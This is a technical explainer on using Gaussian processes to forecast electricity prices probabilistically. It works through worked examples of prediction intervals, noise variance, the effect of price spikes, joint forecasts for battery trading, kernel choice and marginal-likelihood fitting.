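# Gaussian processes as a benchmark for probabilistic forecasting, and their limits on electricity prices

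## Probabilistic price forecasts and the Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that predicts each value as a normal distribution, or bell curve. Statisticians and engineers use it to fit curves to data when they do not know the curve's shape. The width of the bell curve measures how uncertain each prediction is, so researchers often use GPs as a benchmark for new probabilistic forecasting methods. Electricity prices are hard for any such method to forecast. They follow daily and weekly patterns, but they also jump to many times their usual level for an hour or two and can fall below zero on sunny or windy days.

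### What a probabilistic forecast adds

A point forecast is a single number, such as a price of €120 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for electricity between 8 and 9 pm tomorrow. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the future quantity. A model's predictive distribution is the distribution it gives for a value not yet observed.

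The difference matters most to people who must commit before they know the price. In the British day-ahead market, an auction sets the price for each hour of the next day. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) note in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* that at the cut-off for orders, traders do not yet know the next day's demand, its wind and solar output or which power stations will be available. Suppose a retailer supplies households at a fixed €150/MWh and needs 10 MWh for that evening hour. If it buys in the auction and the price is €120, it earns €300. If the price is €747, the peak that the German day-ahead market reached in June 2026, it loses almost €6,000, or about twenty evenings' profit. The retailer could have bought the power weeks earlier at a fixed €135, but to judge whether that is a good deal it needs to know how likely a very high price is, which it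 cannot tell from the €120 figure alone.

A battery owner has a similar problem. An owner who sells the whole charge in the day-ahead auction has nothing left for the intraday market, where trading continues until shortly before delivery, so the value of holding some back depends on the chance that prices will be high. The owner also needs to know how prices in different hours move together, since the profit comes from the difference between the charging and discharging prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan argue that decisions for all flexible plant depend on the joint path of the day's prices, and that a separate distribution for each hour is not quite enough.

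Forecasters usually summarise a predictive distribution by its quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value the price will stay below with probability 95%. Two quantiles form the ends of a prediction interval. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) uses the range from the α quantile to the 1 − α quantile, which should contain the price with probability 1 − 2α, so α = 0.05 gives a 90% interval. The retailer would look mainly at the upper end of the interval.

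Prediction intervals can contain the actual price more or less often than their stated probability, or they can be too wide to act on. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, gave the definitions of calibration and sharpness that most of the field now uses. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Over many 90% intervals, for example, about 90% of the actual values should fall inside, and the share that does is called the coverage. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting and colleagues proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

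They illustrated the rule with a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the second distribution. Another forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense that their intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, but the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the other's are 4.7.

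One forecaster in the same simulation, borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random from three distributions, one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low and one with a standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, so the stated probabilities are off by no more than about a third of a percentage point overall. Good average coverage therefore does not show that the intervals are right on any particular kind of day. The opposite fault is to sacrifice calibration for narrow intervals. *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) describes such forecasts as little more than point forecasts that look precise and understate the risk.

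### How a day-ahead price forms

For each delivery period, the power exchange combines all offers to sell into a supply curve and all bids to buy into a demand curve, and sets the price where the two cross. Most of Europe used to trade electricity by the hour. Since 1 October 2025, the auctions have sold it in quarter-hours, which makes 96 prices a day (SMARD, the German regulator's data site, *15-minute wholesale prices available*).

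The supply curve orders power plants from cheapest to most expensive to run. Wind and solar plants come first because they cost almost nothing to run, followed by coal and gas plants in order of fuel cost. The cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, called the marginal plant, sets the price for everybody. In Britain that plant is nearly always a gas plant. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite figures for 2021, when gas set the wholesale price in 98% of hours while producing just over 40% of the electricity.

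Coal and gas plants have to supply the residual load, the demand left over after wind and solar. When many plants are idle, a small increase in residual load brings in a slightly more expensive station and the price hardly moves, but when nearly all are running, it can multiply the price. For example, during the heatwave of June 2026, the German price reached €747.10/MWh between 8.45 and 9 pm on 24 June, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026). Air conditioning had raised demand, the sun was setting and there was little wind.

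But residual load alone does not explain the price. That month it rose to just over 50 GW on some evenings, whereas in November 2025 it had reached about 64 GW at lower prices. Operators do much of their maintenance in summer, so fewer plants were available in June. Those that ran often started up only for the evening and had to recover their start-up costs within a few hours. A forecaster who knew the next day's demand, wind and sunshine exactly would still have misjudged that evening's price without knowing which plants were out of service.

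Negative prices occur at the other end of the curve. On 1 May 2026, a public holiday in most of Europe with an almost cloudless sky, solar output was very high and demand was low. German prices that day were among the lowest of the quarter, which had a minimum of −€500/MWh. A producer may pay to stay on the grid because stopping and restarting a plant costs more, or because a contract or subsidy rewards output whatever the price. *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, attributes such prices to a lack of flexibility with technical, regulatory or contractual causes. It reports that Spanish prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier.

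Storage should smooth out these price swings, since battery operators buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. As of late 2026, the effect varies by country and is still small in Europe. The IEA reports gaps of up to $600/MWh between midday and evening prices in several markets during the June heatwaves, and Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *How Europe's electricity markets survived the stress test of the heatwave* (2026) records hourly prices close to €1,000/MWh in Central and Eastern Europe over the summer.

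Germany has batteries with more than 21 GW of output, but most of that is in people's homes. Kyllmann (2026) explains in *Germany could curb power price swings, reduce renewable subsidies with batteries* that most home batteries start charging in the morning, regardless of the market price, and are full by midday, when solar output peaks. Kyllmann also reports a simulation by the research institute Fraunhofer ISE, using the actual bids of 2025, in which another 20 GW of two-hour batteries that responded to prices removed about 88% of the hours above €200/MWh and 53% of those with negative prices. Two industry associations, one of them for storage companies, commissioned the simulation, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

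The change has already happened in Australia. Heynes (2026) reports in *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* that the average price spread batteries could earn in the main eastern grid fell by 85% in a year, to AU$51/MWh in the second quarter of 2026. Mild weather contributed to the fall, and Australia sets prices every five minutes instead of in a day-ahead auction, so the figure does not carry over directly to Europe. By October, batteries were buying so much power at noon that midday prices had risen from around zero to AU$25–30/MWh within a month, according to Leitch (2026) in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*.

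### The Gaussian process in a picture

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. In a price forecast, each curve is one way the price might run over the past week and the coming day. The forecaster chooses a distribution that favours certain curves, such as those that change gradually and repeat roughly the same shape every 24 hours. Fitting it to last week's prices is like drawing an enormous number of curves at random and discarding every one that misses those prices. The remaining curves lie close together around the observed prices and spread out after the last one, where no data constrain them. Their values at 8 pm tomorrow form a distribution, and the range that holds the middle 90% of them is a 90% interval for the curve.

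Actual prices scatter around any smooth curve, so a curve does not have to pass exactly through the observed prices, but it gets more weight the closer it comes to them. This scatter also makes the interval for the price wider than the interval for the curve. Drawing the curves is unnecessary in practice, because for normal distributions a short matrix calculation gives the exact result of drawing infinitely many.

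The standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) defines a Gaussian process as a set of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here the random variables are the heights of the unknown curve, one for every moment. The heights at 6, 7, 8 and 9 pm, for example, follow a four-dimensional normal distribution, with four means and a four-by-four table of covariances. A GP therefore gives the battery owner the joint distribution of tomorrow's hourly prices as well as a separate interval for each hour.

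The covariances come from the kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns the covariance between the heights of the curve at those inputs. Suppose the heights at 7 and 8 pm each have a mean of €100 and a standard deviation of €40. If the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.9, then learning that the curve was at €140 at 7 pm raises the mean for 8 pm to €136 and reduces its standard deviation to about €17. If the correlation is zero, learning the height at 7 pm doesn't change the mean or standard deviation for 8 pm.

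A kernel whose covariance fades slowly with distance produces smooth, slowly changing curves, and one with high covariance between 8 pm today and 8 pm yesterday produces a daily cycle. The inputs can also be quantities other than time, so two hours months apart can count as close together if their forecasts of demand, wind and gas prices are similar. Every kernel has a few adjustable numbers, called hyperparameters, such as the distance over which covariance fades. The forecaster sets these and the size of the scatter to fit past data.

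### Three assumptions

Tan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes in Power Systems*, count well-calibrated uncertainty among the main advantages of the method. Their forecasting example is electricity demand, which they predict from recent consumption and temperature. Demand is much less volatile than price, and the prediction intervals are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The standard model assumes normal noise, a normal prior over functions, and one set of hyperparameters for all times.

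With normal noise, the model treats each observed price as the height of the curve plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero. In engineering this error often comes from measurement. An auction price contains no measurement error, so in a price model it represents whatever the inputs leave out, such as a power station failure or the start-up costs in a bid. The normal distribution is symmetric and has very thin tails. A value more than four standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 32,000 independent draws, or roughly once a year in a market with 96 prices a day.

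A normal prior over functions describes the price curve before any data are observed. Under this prior, a rise above the average is exactly as likely as an equal fall below it, and very large departures are rare everywhere. The way prices form gives little reason to expect either. The supply curve is steep when generating capacity is scarce and fairly flat in the middle, so an extra 3 GW of demand may add a few euros on a mild afternoon and hundreds on an evening like that of 24 June. Prices would therefore not be normally distributed even if demand and weather were.

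Using one set of hyperparameters for all times means that the typical size of the swings, how quickly they fade and the amount of noise are the same in January as in June, and at 3 am as at 8 pm. German prices in the second quarter of 2026 fit this poorly, since 68 of the 86 quarter-hours above €300/MWh fell within the 13 days of the heatwave. The same problem arises more slowly in Australia, where a model fitted to prices from before the batteries arrived will give intervals suited to a market whose daily swings were several times larger.

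## Computing a prediction interval

To forecast a price with a Gaussian process, the forecaster uses the joint distribution of past and future prices to compute the distribution of the future price given the past ones, a step called conditioning. If the joint distribution is normal, the result is normal too, so the forecast consists of a mean and a variance. Rasmussen and Williams derive both in their chapter *Regression*. Their formulas take the hyperparameters as given, so in practice the forecaster first fits them to past data.

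### Conditioning on past prices

Let y be the list of observed prices and m the prior mean, which is the price the forecaster would predict without any recent data. The noise, the random error that separates each price from the curve, has variance σ². The kernel supplies three more quantities:

- s², the variance of the curve's height at the time of the forecast, before any data;
- k, the list of covariances between that height and the heights at the observed times;
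- K, the table of covariances among the heights at the observed times.

The errors in different prices are independent, so they add σ² to the variance of each price and leave the covariance between any two prices unchanged. The covariance table of the observed prices is therefore K + σ²I, where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The next step splits the future height into a part that follows from the observed prices and a remainder:

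future height = m + wᵀ(y − m) + remainder

Here w is a list of weights, one for each observed price, and wᵀ(y − m) means "multiply each price's distance from the prior mean by its weight and add up the results". The forecaster chooses the weights so that the remainder has zero covariance with every observed price. The future height has covariances k with the observed prices, and the weighted sum has covariances (K + σ²I)w with them, so the weights must satisfy

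(K + σ²I)w = k

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Learning the observed prices therefore fixes the weighted sum but gives no information about the remainder, which keeps its mean of zero and its original variance. That variance is s² minus the variance of the weighted sum, which works out at wᵀk. The forecast for the curve is thus a normal distribution with

mean = m + wᵀ(y − m)

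variance = s² − wᵀk

The future price also contains a new random error with variance σ², independent of the past, so the variance of the price is s² − wᵀk + σ². A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and a 90% interval extends 1.645.

With many prices, solving for the weights takes the most computation, because the work grows with the cube of the number of observations. *Gaussian Process Inference*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts the traditional limit at about 10,000 observations, although newer methods can handle millions. At 96 prices a day, 10,000 observations cover about 104 days. Europe's switch from hourly to quarter-hourly prices quadrupled the number of observations in a given period, which multiplied the work by 64.

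### Two prices by hand

As an example, we can forecast tomorrow's price for 8 to 9 pm from the prices for the same hour yesterday and today. We assume a prior mean of €60/MWh, a variance of 400 for the curve (a standard deviation of €20) and a variance of 25 for the noise (a standard deviation of €5). The kernel gives the curve's heights a correlation of 0.8 when they are one day apart and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when they are two days apart. The price was €70 yesterday and is €90 today.

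Today's and yesterday's heights have a covariance of 0.8 × 400 = 320. Tomorrow's height has a covariance of 320 with today's and 256 with yesterday's. Each observed price has a variance of 400 + 25 = 425. The two weights, w₁ for yesterday and w₂ for today, therefore solve

425w₁ + 320w₂ = 256

320w₁ + 425w₂ = 320

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.08 and w₂ ≈ 0.69. Yesterday's price was €10 above the prior mean and today's is €30 above it, so the forecast mean is 60 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.69 × 30 ≈ €81.6. The variance of the curve is 400 − (0.08 × 256 + 0.69 × 320) ≈ 158, using unrounded weights. Adding the noise variance gives 183 for the price, so the standard deviation is €13.5. The 95% interval runs from €55 to €108.

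Yesterday's price has so little weight because, with this kernel, it only helps correct for noise in today's price. Without noise, today's weight would be 0.8 and yesterday's zero. Because part of today's €90 could be random error, the calculation moves a little weight to yesterday's price and some to the prior mean, which has the remaining 0.23.

### Leaving out the noise

An interval based on the variance of the curve alone would run from €57 to €106. Because it leaves out the noise, it is slightly too narrow for the price and would contain it 93% of the time instead of 95%. The error grows with the noise. If the noise variance were 400, as large as that of the curve, a nominal 95% interval that left out the noise would contain the price only about 77% of the time.

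The mistake is easy to make because textbooks and software often report the uncertainty of the curve by default. *Gaussian Process Inference* simulates 50 noisy observations of a known curve and fits a GP to them. The 95% band for the curve contains the whole true curve, but the text notes that we shouldn't expect it to contain the data points. The code adds the noise variance to get a band for the data points, but the summary formula for a new observation on the same page omits it.

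*Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2020) includes the noise in the kernel as a "white noise" term, which has a variance but no covariance between different times. Its formulas therefore contain no σ², although the forecast variance still includes the noise. Someone who copies those formulas but keeps the noise outside the kernel will leave it out of the forecast variance.

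Two studies of electricity prices give an interval formula that leaves out the noise. In *Electricity Price Prediction using Multi-Kernel Gaussian Process Regression*, Das, Schlüter and Schneider (2024) define their 95% interval for German prices using only the standard deviation of the curve. Several actual prices in July 2022 fell outside it, which they attribute to spikes and heavy-tailed noise. That is plausible for 2022, but if their code follows the printed formula, the intervals would have been too narrow even with normally distributed noise.

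The appendix of *Gaussian Processes for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Arpino, Shih and colleagues, 2021) has the same gap, but a missing noise term is probably not the main reason the paper's 90% intervals were too narrow. Over a test year of hourly prices, these contained 85.75% of the actual prices, while the 50% intervals contained 49.66%. Omitting the noise would shrink both kinds of interval by roughly the same factor, and a shrinkage large enough to explain the 85.75% would have reduced the coverage of the 50% intervals to about 45%. Arpino and colleagues suggest that the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which fits the pattern better.

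### A spike moves the forecast but not its width

Suppose that today's price is €360 instead of €90. The weights depend only on the covariances, so they are still 0.08 and 0.69. The forecast mean rises to 60 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.69 × 300 ≈ €268. The standard deviation is still €13.5, so the 95% interval, from €242 to €295, is as wide as before.

The observed prices determine the weighted sum, and the uncertainty comes from the remainder, which is independent of them. The variance formula therefore doesn't contain y, so as long as the hyperparameters stay fixed, the width of the interval depends on when the forecaster observed prices, not on what they were. Deleting today's price would widen the interval from €26.50 to about €32 on either side, whereas a spike of €360 leaves its width unchanged.

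Under the same model, that spike was practically impossible. Given only yesterday's price of €70, the model would have forecast €67.5 for today with a standard deviation of €13.6, which puts €360 more than 21 standard deviations above the mean. A human forecaster would be much less sure about tomorrow after such an error, but a GP with fixed hyperparameters would make its next forecast with the usual standard deviation.

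This is a serious fault for electricity prices because the day after a spike is especially hard to predict. If the cause was a heatwave that will last another week, the next evening could be just as expensive or worse. If it was a power station failure that engineers have since repaired, the price may go straight back to €90, which would be 13 standard deviations below the forecast. The interval from €242 to €295 allows for neither. Suppose the retailer with fixed-price customers could buy tomorrow's power in advance at €250. The model gives a 91% chance that the auction price will be higher, so the offer looks like a bargain, even though the price may well fall back to normal.

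The observed prices do affect the width indirectly, because the forecaster fits the hyperparameters to them, as *Gaussian Process Inference* notes. Refitting after a spike will usually give a larger variance for the curve, the noise or both. But with one set of hyperparameters for all times, this widens the intervals on calm days as well. If the forecaster fits the model to the logarithm of the price, an interval of constant width on the logarithmic scale covers a constant percentage range in euros. It would be wider after a spike, but only in proportion to the level of the forecast.

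The width can also vary from day to day if the model has inputs other than time, such as forecasts of demand and wind power. The variance is then larger for a day whose inputs are unlike any in the past data, for example one with record demand. This would have been of limited help with the German price spike of 24 June 2026, because residual load that month stayed well below its peak of the previous November. A model with residual load as its main input would have had similar values in its past data, so it would have given that evening an interval of ordinary width.

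### Further ahead

The covariance between the future height and the observed prices weakens as the forecast horizon grows. In the two-day example, each extra day multiplies both weights by 0.8. The mean therefore moves back towards the prior mean of €60, and the interval widens towards the width it would have without any data, about €40 on either side.

| Days ahead | Mean and 95% interval if today's price is €90 | Mean and 95% interval if today's price is €360 |
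|---|---|---|
| 1 | €82 (55 to 108) | €268 (242 to 295) |
| 3 | €74 (38 to 109) | €193 (158 to 229) |
| 7 | €66 (26 to 105) | €115 (75 to 154) |
| 14 | €61 (21 to 102) | €71 (31 to 112) |
| Very far | €60 (20 to 100) | €60 (20 to 100) |

A single evening's spike still raises the forecast a week later by almost €50. Real spikes often vanish within hours, but the kernel applies the same decay rate to a spike as to a gradual rise in gas prices.

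How quickly the forecast returns to the prior mean depends on the kernel. For the very smooth RBF kernel, Corani and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a model can forecast about one length-scale ahead before it reverts. The length-scale is roughly the distance over which the curve can change substantially, and for hourly prices it may be only a few hours. If it is six hours, the correlation between the last price known before the auction, for 11 pm tonight, and the price at 8 pm tomorrow is below 0.01, so today's prices have almost no effect on the forecast for tomorrow evening.

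Practical models avoid this by adding other components to the kernel. Arpino and colleagues split their fitted forecast into its components. The one for gradual, non-repeating changes reverted to zero with a large variance after the last observation. Those that repeat every 12 and 24 hours hardly changed, because a kernel with a daily cycle gives 8 pm tomorrow a high correlation with 8 pm on earlier days. The component based on electricity demand forecasts was the largest part of the signal, and it did not have to extrapolate because the next day's demand forecast usually lay among values that had occurred before. The forecast for tomorrow evening therefore comes mainly from the usual shape of the day and the expected demand, and the prior mean matters less than in the two-day example.

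A flat interval at long horizons can still be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, notes that a GP's error may keep rising as the forecast moves away from the data, while its variance does not reliably rise too. The two-week interval of €21 to €102 is sensible if prices fluctuate around €60. But if gas has doubled in price, the electricity price may settle at a new level, and the model will confidently forecast a return to the old one.

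### All the hours of a day together

The same calculation gives a joint forecast for several hours. Each hour has its own list of covariances k and its own weights w. The covariance between the forecasts for two hours is the kernel's value for that pair, minus the dot product of one hour's w and the other's k. A 24-hour forecast therefore has a list of 24 means and a 24-by-24 table of covariances. Noise adds σ² to each variance on the diagonal and doesn't change the other entries.

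The correlation between two forecasts is usually lower than the correlation in the kernel. In the two-day example, heights one day apart have a correlation of 0.8, but the forecast prices for tomorrow and the day after have a correlation of only 0.57. The correlation falls because the observed prices already account for part of what the two days have in common, and the noise in each price is independent. The remaining correlation measures how much the two forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

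This tendency matters for anyone whose profit depends on more than one price. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, calculate the risk for a battery that buys in one hour and sells in another. Ignoring losses in the battery, the variance of the profit per MWh is

σ_b² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_bσ_s

where σ_b and σ_s are the standard deviations of the buying and selling prices and ρ is their correlation. Suppose that the forecast is €40 at 1 pm and €120 at 8 pm, each with a standard deviation of €20. The expected profit is €80. If the two prices are independent, the profit has a standard deviation of €28 and a 14% chance of being below €50. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is only €13 and the chance is about 1%. The intervals for the separate hours are the same in both cases, so they can't tell the owner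 which applies.

For a retailer, by contrast, positive correlation between hourly prices increases the uncertainty in the total cost. A retailer that must buy 10 MWh in each of four evening hours, again with standard deviations of €20 per MWh, faces a standard deviation of €400 in its total cost if the prices are independent and about €770 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. When prices are correlated, a high price in one hour tends to come with high prices in the others, so the errors add up. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Grothe, Kächele and Krüger, 2022) builds joint forecasts partly for this purpose and uses them to construct intervals for a weighted sum of consecutive prices. A GP gives such an interval directly, because any weighted sum of jointly normal prices is itself normal.

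The battery owner can also use the joint distribution to choose a schedule. In a simple procedure from Hirsch and Ziel, the owner draws many possible price paths for the next day from the joint forecast and calculates the profit of every pair of buying and selling hours on every path. The owner then picks the pair with the best result, such as the highest expected profit or the smallest average loss on the worst days. Hourly prices give 276 pairs to compare, and quarter-hourly prices give 4,560. For more complicated schedules, Hirsch and Ziel recommend standard optimisation software.

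However, some schedules need no joint forecast. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, identified the simplest sufficient forecast for each of several decisions. If the owner of a battery or other plant fixes in advance how much to buy and sell in each hour, and cares only about expected profit, the expected prices are enough. Profit is then a sum of prices multiplied by fixed amounts, so its average depends only on the average prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan's claim that decisions for all flexible plant depend on the joint path of prices is therefore too broad.

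The owner needs the joint distribution to limit risk, as in the battery example, or to submit bids that depend on the price. For example, a battery might buy at 1 pm only if the price is below €50. Whether it has anything to sell at 8 pm then depends on the 1 pm price, so the owner needs to know which evening prices tend to follow a low afternoon price. Beykirch and colleagues show that price-dependent bids require the full joint distribution for storage, but only the joint distribution of neighbouring periods for a power station with start-up costs. The owner of a station without start-up costs needs no price forecast, because they can offer its power at its running cost.

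The value of the joint forecast depends on the correlation. Beykirch and colleagues simulated a power station with start-up costs over two periods, using normally distributed prices. The station earned significantly more with the joint distribution than with the two separate distributions only when the correlation was very strong. Electricity prices may well meet that condition in some hours. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports that the part of German day-ahead prices left unexplained after modelling is highly correlated across hours, especially around noon.

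Arpino and colleagues observe that most studies of electricity prices predict a separate distribution for each of the 24 hours, which discards the covariances between hours. Using a GP does not guarantee a joint forecast. Das and colleagues, for example, train a GP on the prices of one particular hour over the past 365 days, which gives covariances between days but none between the hours of the same day. Arpino and colleagues instead put all hours into one model with time as an input, so the covariances between hours follow from the forecaster's chosen kernel and are only as realistic as that kernel.

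## Choosing the kernel and fitting its parameters

The forecaster chooses the form of the kernel, which controls what patterns in past prices continue into the forecast. An optimisation program usually sets the kernel's hyperparameters, which determine how wide the prediction interval is. A poor choice at either step can make the interval far too narrow without warning from the software.

### Standard kernels

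Most kernels for time series are stationary, meaning the covariance between two values of the curve depends only on the gap d between their times. The variance s² sets the size of the swings, and the length-scale ℓ sets how fast the correlation fades. The table below gives formulas from *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series* (Kitagawa, 2026), with examples of the resulting correlations between prices in the columns on the right. The examples use a length-scale of 6 hours in the first three rows and a period p of 24 hours in the last two.

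| Kernel | Covariance at gap d | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²) | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Matérn-3/2 | s² (1 + √3d/ℓ) exp(−√3d/ℓ) | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Matérn-1/2 | s² exp(−d/ℓ) | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Periodic | s² exp(−2 sin²(πd/p)/ℓ²), with ℓ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Locally periodic | periodic × exp(−d²/2L²), with L = 14 days | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

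The RBF and Matérn kernels differ mainly in how rough their curves are. RBF curves bend gently everywhere, Matérn-3/2 curves can change slope abruptly, and Matérn-1/2 curves are jagged like a share price. For a curve with a standard deviation of €40 and a length scale of six hours, the change from one hour to the next has a standard deviation of about €6.60 with the RBF kernel, €10.50 with Matérn-3/2 and €22 with Matérn-1/2. Matérn-5/2 curves are smoother than Matérn-3/2 curves, and the Matérn kernel approaches the RBF as the number in its name increases.

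A kernel with the wrong degree of smoothness can predict badly. Kitagawa fitted the smooth RBF kernel and the rough Matérn-1/2 kernel to 70 of 200 measurements of a ship's rolling motion, which is very smooth. He then calculated the log-likelihood of the other 130, which is the logarithm of the probability density the model gave them. The RBF kernel scored 58.8 and Matérn-1/2 scored −69.5, where higher is better. With electricity prices the danger is probably too smooth a kernel, because a price can jump when a more expensive power station becomes the marginal plant. An RBF kernel can fit such jumps only with a very short length-scale or a large noise variance.

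Forecasts from all three of these kernels return to the prior mean, within about a day if the length-scale is 6 hours. The periodic kernel avoids this by wrapping time around a circle once per period. As Saad and Walker (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Seasonality*, it replaces the time difference d in the RBF formula with the straight-line distance between two points on the circle, which is 2 sin(πd/p) for a circle of radius 1 and a period p. Times exactly one period apart then have zero distance between them and a correlation of 1.

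A purely periodic kernel makes the very strong assumption that the price curve has a correlation of 1 between the same hour on any two days. The curve then has exactly the same height at 8 pm tomorrow as it had at 8 pm ten years ago, and the forecast interval never widens with the horizon. If batteries raise midday prices, as they did in Australia in 2026, the model will average the old daily shape with the new one. The locally periodic kernel allows the shape to drift. With the values in the table, today's curve has a correlation of nearly 1 with yesterday's at the same hour, but only 0.14 with the curve from four weeks ago.

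The linear kernel is not stationary. Its covariance between times t and t′ is a² + b²tt′, where a² is the variance of a straight line's starting level and b² the variance of its slope. Functions drawn from this kernel are straight lines, so a GP with only this kernel is a Bayesian linear regression that extrapolates a trend indefinitely. The forecast interval widens in proportion to the horizon. For example, an uncertainty of €0.10 per day in the slope adds a standard deviation of €3 after a month and €36.50 after a year.

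The spectral mixture kernel is a sum of several components of the form

s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²) cos(d/τ)

Each component is a wave that repeats every 2πτ and gradually loses its correlation. Unlike the other stationary kernels above, it can make heights half a cycle apart negatively correlated. With enough components, the kernel can approximate almost any stationary kernel, including those with cycles the forecaster had not thought of. But Corani and colleagues point out that it is hard to fit, because the optimiser can stop at many different settings and there is no clear place to start.

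### Sums and products

The sum or product of two kernels is also a kernel. A sum describes a curve made of independent parts. For hourly prices, these might be a daily cycle, a weekly cycle, a slow drift for fuel costs, and changes that last a few hours, modelled with a Matérn kernel. The price model of Arpino and colleagues is a sum of this kind, with repeating, irregular and demand-driven parts.

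The sum of a periodic kernel and an RBF kernel describes a fixed daily shape on a changing level. Their product, the locally periodic kernel, describes a daily shape that itself changes, because a product gives two function values a high covariance only if both kernels do. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a cycle whose swings grow over time.

The parts of a sum help check whether a forecast makes sense, but they are less certain than the total. Saad and Walker show that the seasonal and non-seasonal parts are independent before conditioning on data and generally correlated afterwards, because both account for the same observations. A model might predict the 8 pm price with little uncertainty but leave much more uncertainty about how much of it is due to the daily cycle. Kitagawa adds that the factors of a product cannot be interpreted this way, since the product of two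 Gaussian processes is generally not a Gaussian process.

Kitagawa also measured how much each kernel in a sum contributes, using 155 observations of wholesale hardware sales, a series with a trend and a yearly cycle. A sum of linear, RBF and periodic kernels, fitted to 70 of the observations, gave the rest a log-likelihood of 72.6. This fell only to 66.8 without the linear kernel, because the RBF kernel could follow the trend, but to −24.9 without the periodic kernel. The periodic kernel alone scored −119. It could not follow the trend, so the optimiser set its variance to almost zero and treated the whole series as noise.

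The slowly varying parts of a kernel matter most for forecasts beyond the data. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, tested kernels on atmospheric records of two refrigerant gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, whose concentrations rose and then declined. Each model was fitted to at least 18 years of monthly data and predicted four more years, in some cases backwards in time. Where the record turned within those four years, the RBF kernel continued the trend in the fitted data, with a narrow interval that missed the turn. With a sum of a constant, several very slow waves and a Matérn kernel, the forecast flattened out instead, and its wider interval contained the observations. Power prices turned as sharply after the energy crisis of 2022, so a smooth kernel with a long length-scale could fail on them in the same way.

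### Fitting by marginal likelihood

The usual way to fit the hyperparameters is to choose the values under which the observed prices were most probable. This probability density is called the marginal likelihood, because the calculation averages over all the curves that the kernel allows. With C = K + σ²I for the covariance table of the n observed prices, its logarithm is

−½(y − m)ᵀC⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log 2π

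The first term measures how well the model fits the data, using the squared distance of the prices from the prior mean in units of the variation the model expects. The second penalizes complexity. The determinant |C| is large when the model spreads its probability over a wide range of possible price series, which leaves less for the series that occurred. The third is a constant.

We can see the trade-off in the earlier example, where the prior mean is €60, yesterday's price was €70 and today's is €90. We keep the day-to-day correlation at 0.8 and the noise variance at 25, and change only the standard deviation of the curve.

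| Standard deviation of the curve | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | −4.17 | −4.56 | −8.7 |
| €20 | −1.49 | −5.63 | −7.1 |
| €40 | −0.43 | −6.91 | −7.3 |

A curve with a width of €10 makes a price of €90 very unlikely. A width of €40 makes that price plausible, but also gives more probability to many prices that did not occur. The best balance is a width of about €25. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls this balance a Bayesian Occam's razor, since it favours the simplest kernel that explains the data.

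The table also shows why a GP fitted to little data is often over-confident. The €40 curve is only about 20% less likely than the €20 curve, yet it would widen tomorrow's 95% interval from ±€26.50 to ±€49. Two prices are too few to distinguish these models, but the standard method picks the best value and calculates the interval as if that value were certain.

The same thing happens with longer series and more hyperparameters. Kitagawa fitted an RBF kernel to 30 of the 200 ship measurements and estimated a noise variance of 0.0010. With all 200 the estimate was 0.0062, so the small sample underestimated the noise standard deviation by a factor of about 2.5. Under the model fitted to 30 measurements, the other 170 had a log-likelihood of −78.9, whereas the best possible settings of the same kernel would have given 35.5. The 35.5 is an upper limit, because those settings were chosen using the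 170 measurements themselves.

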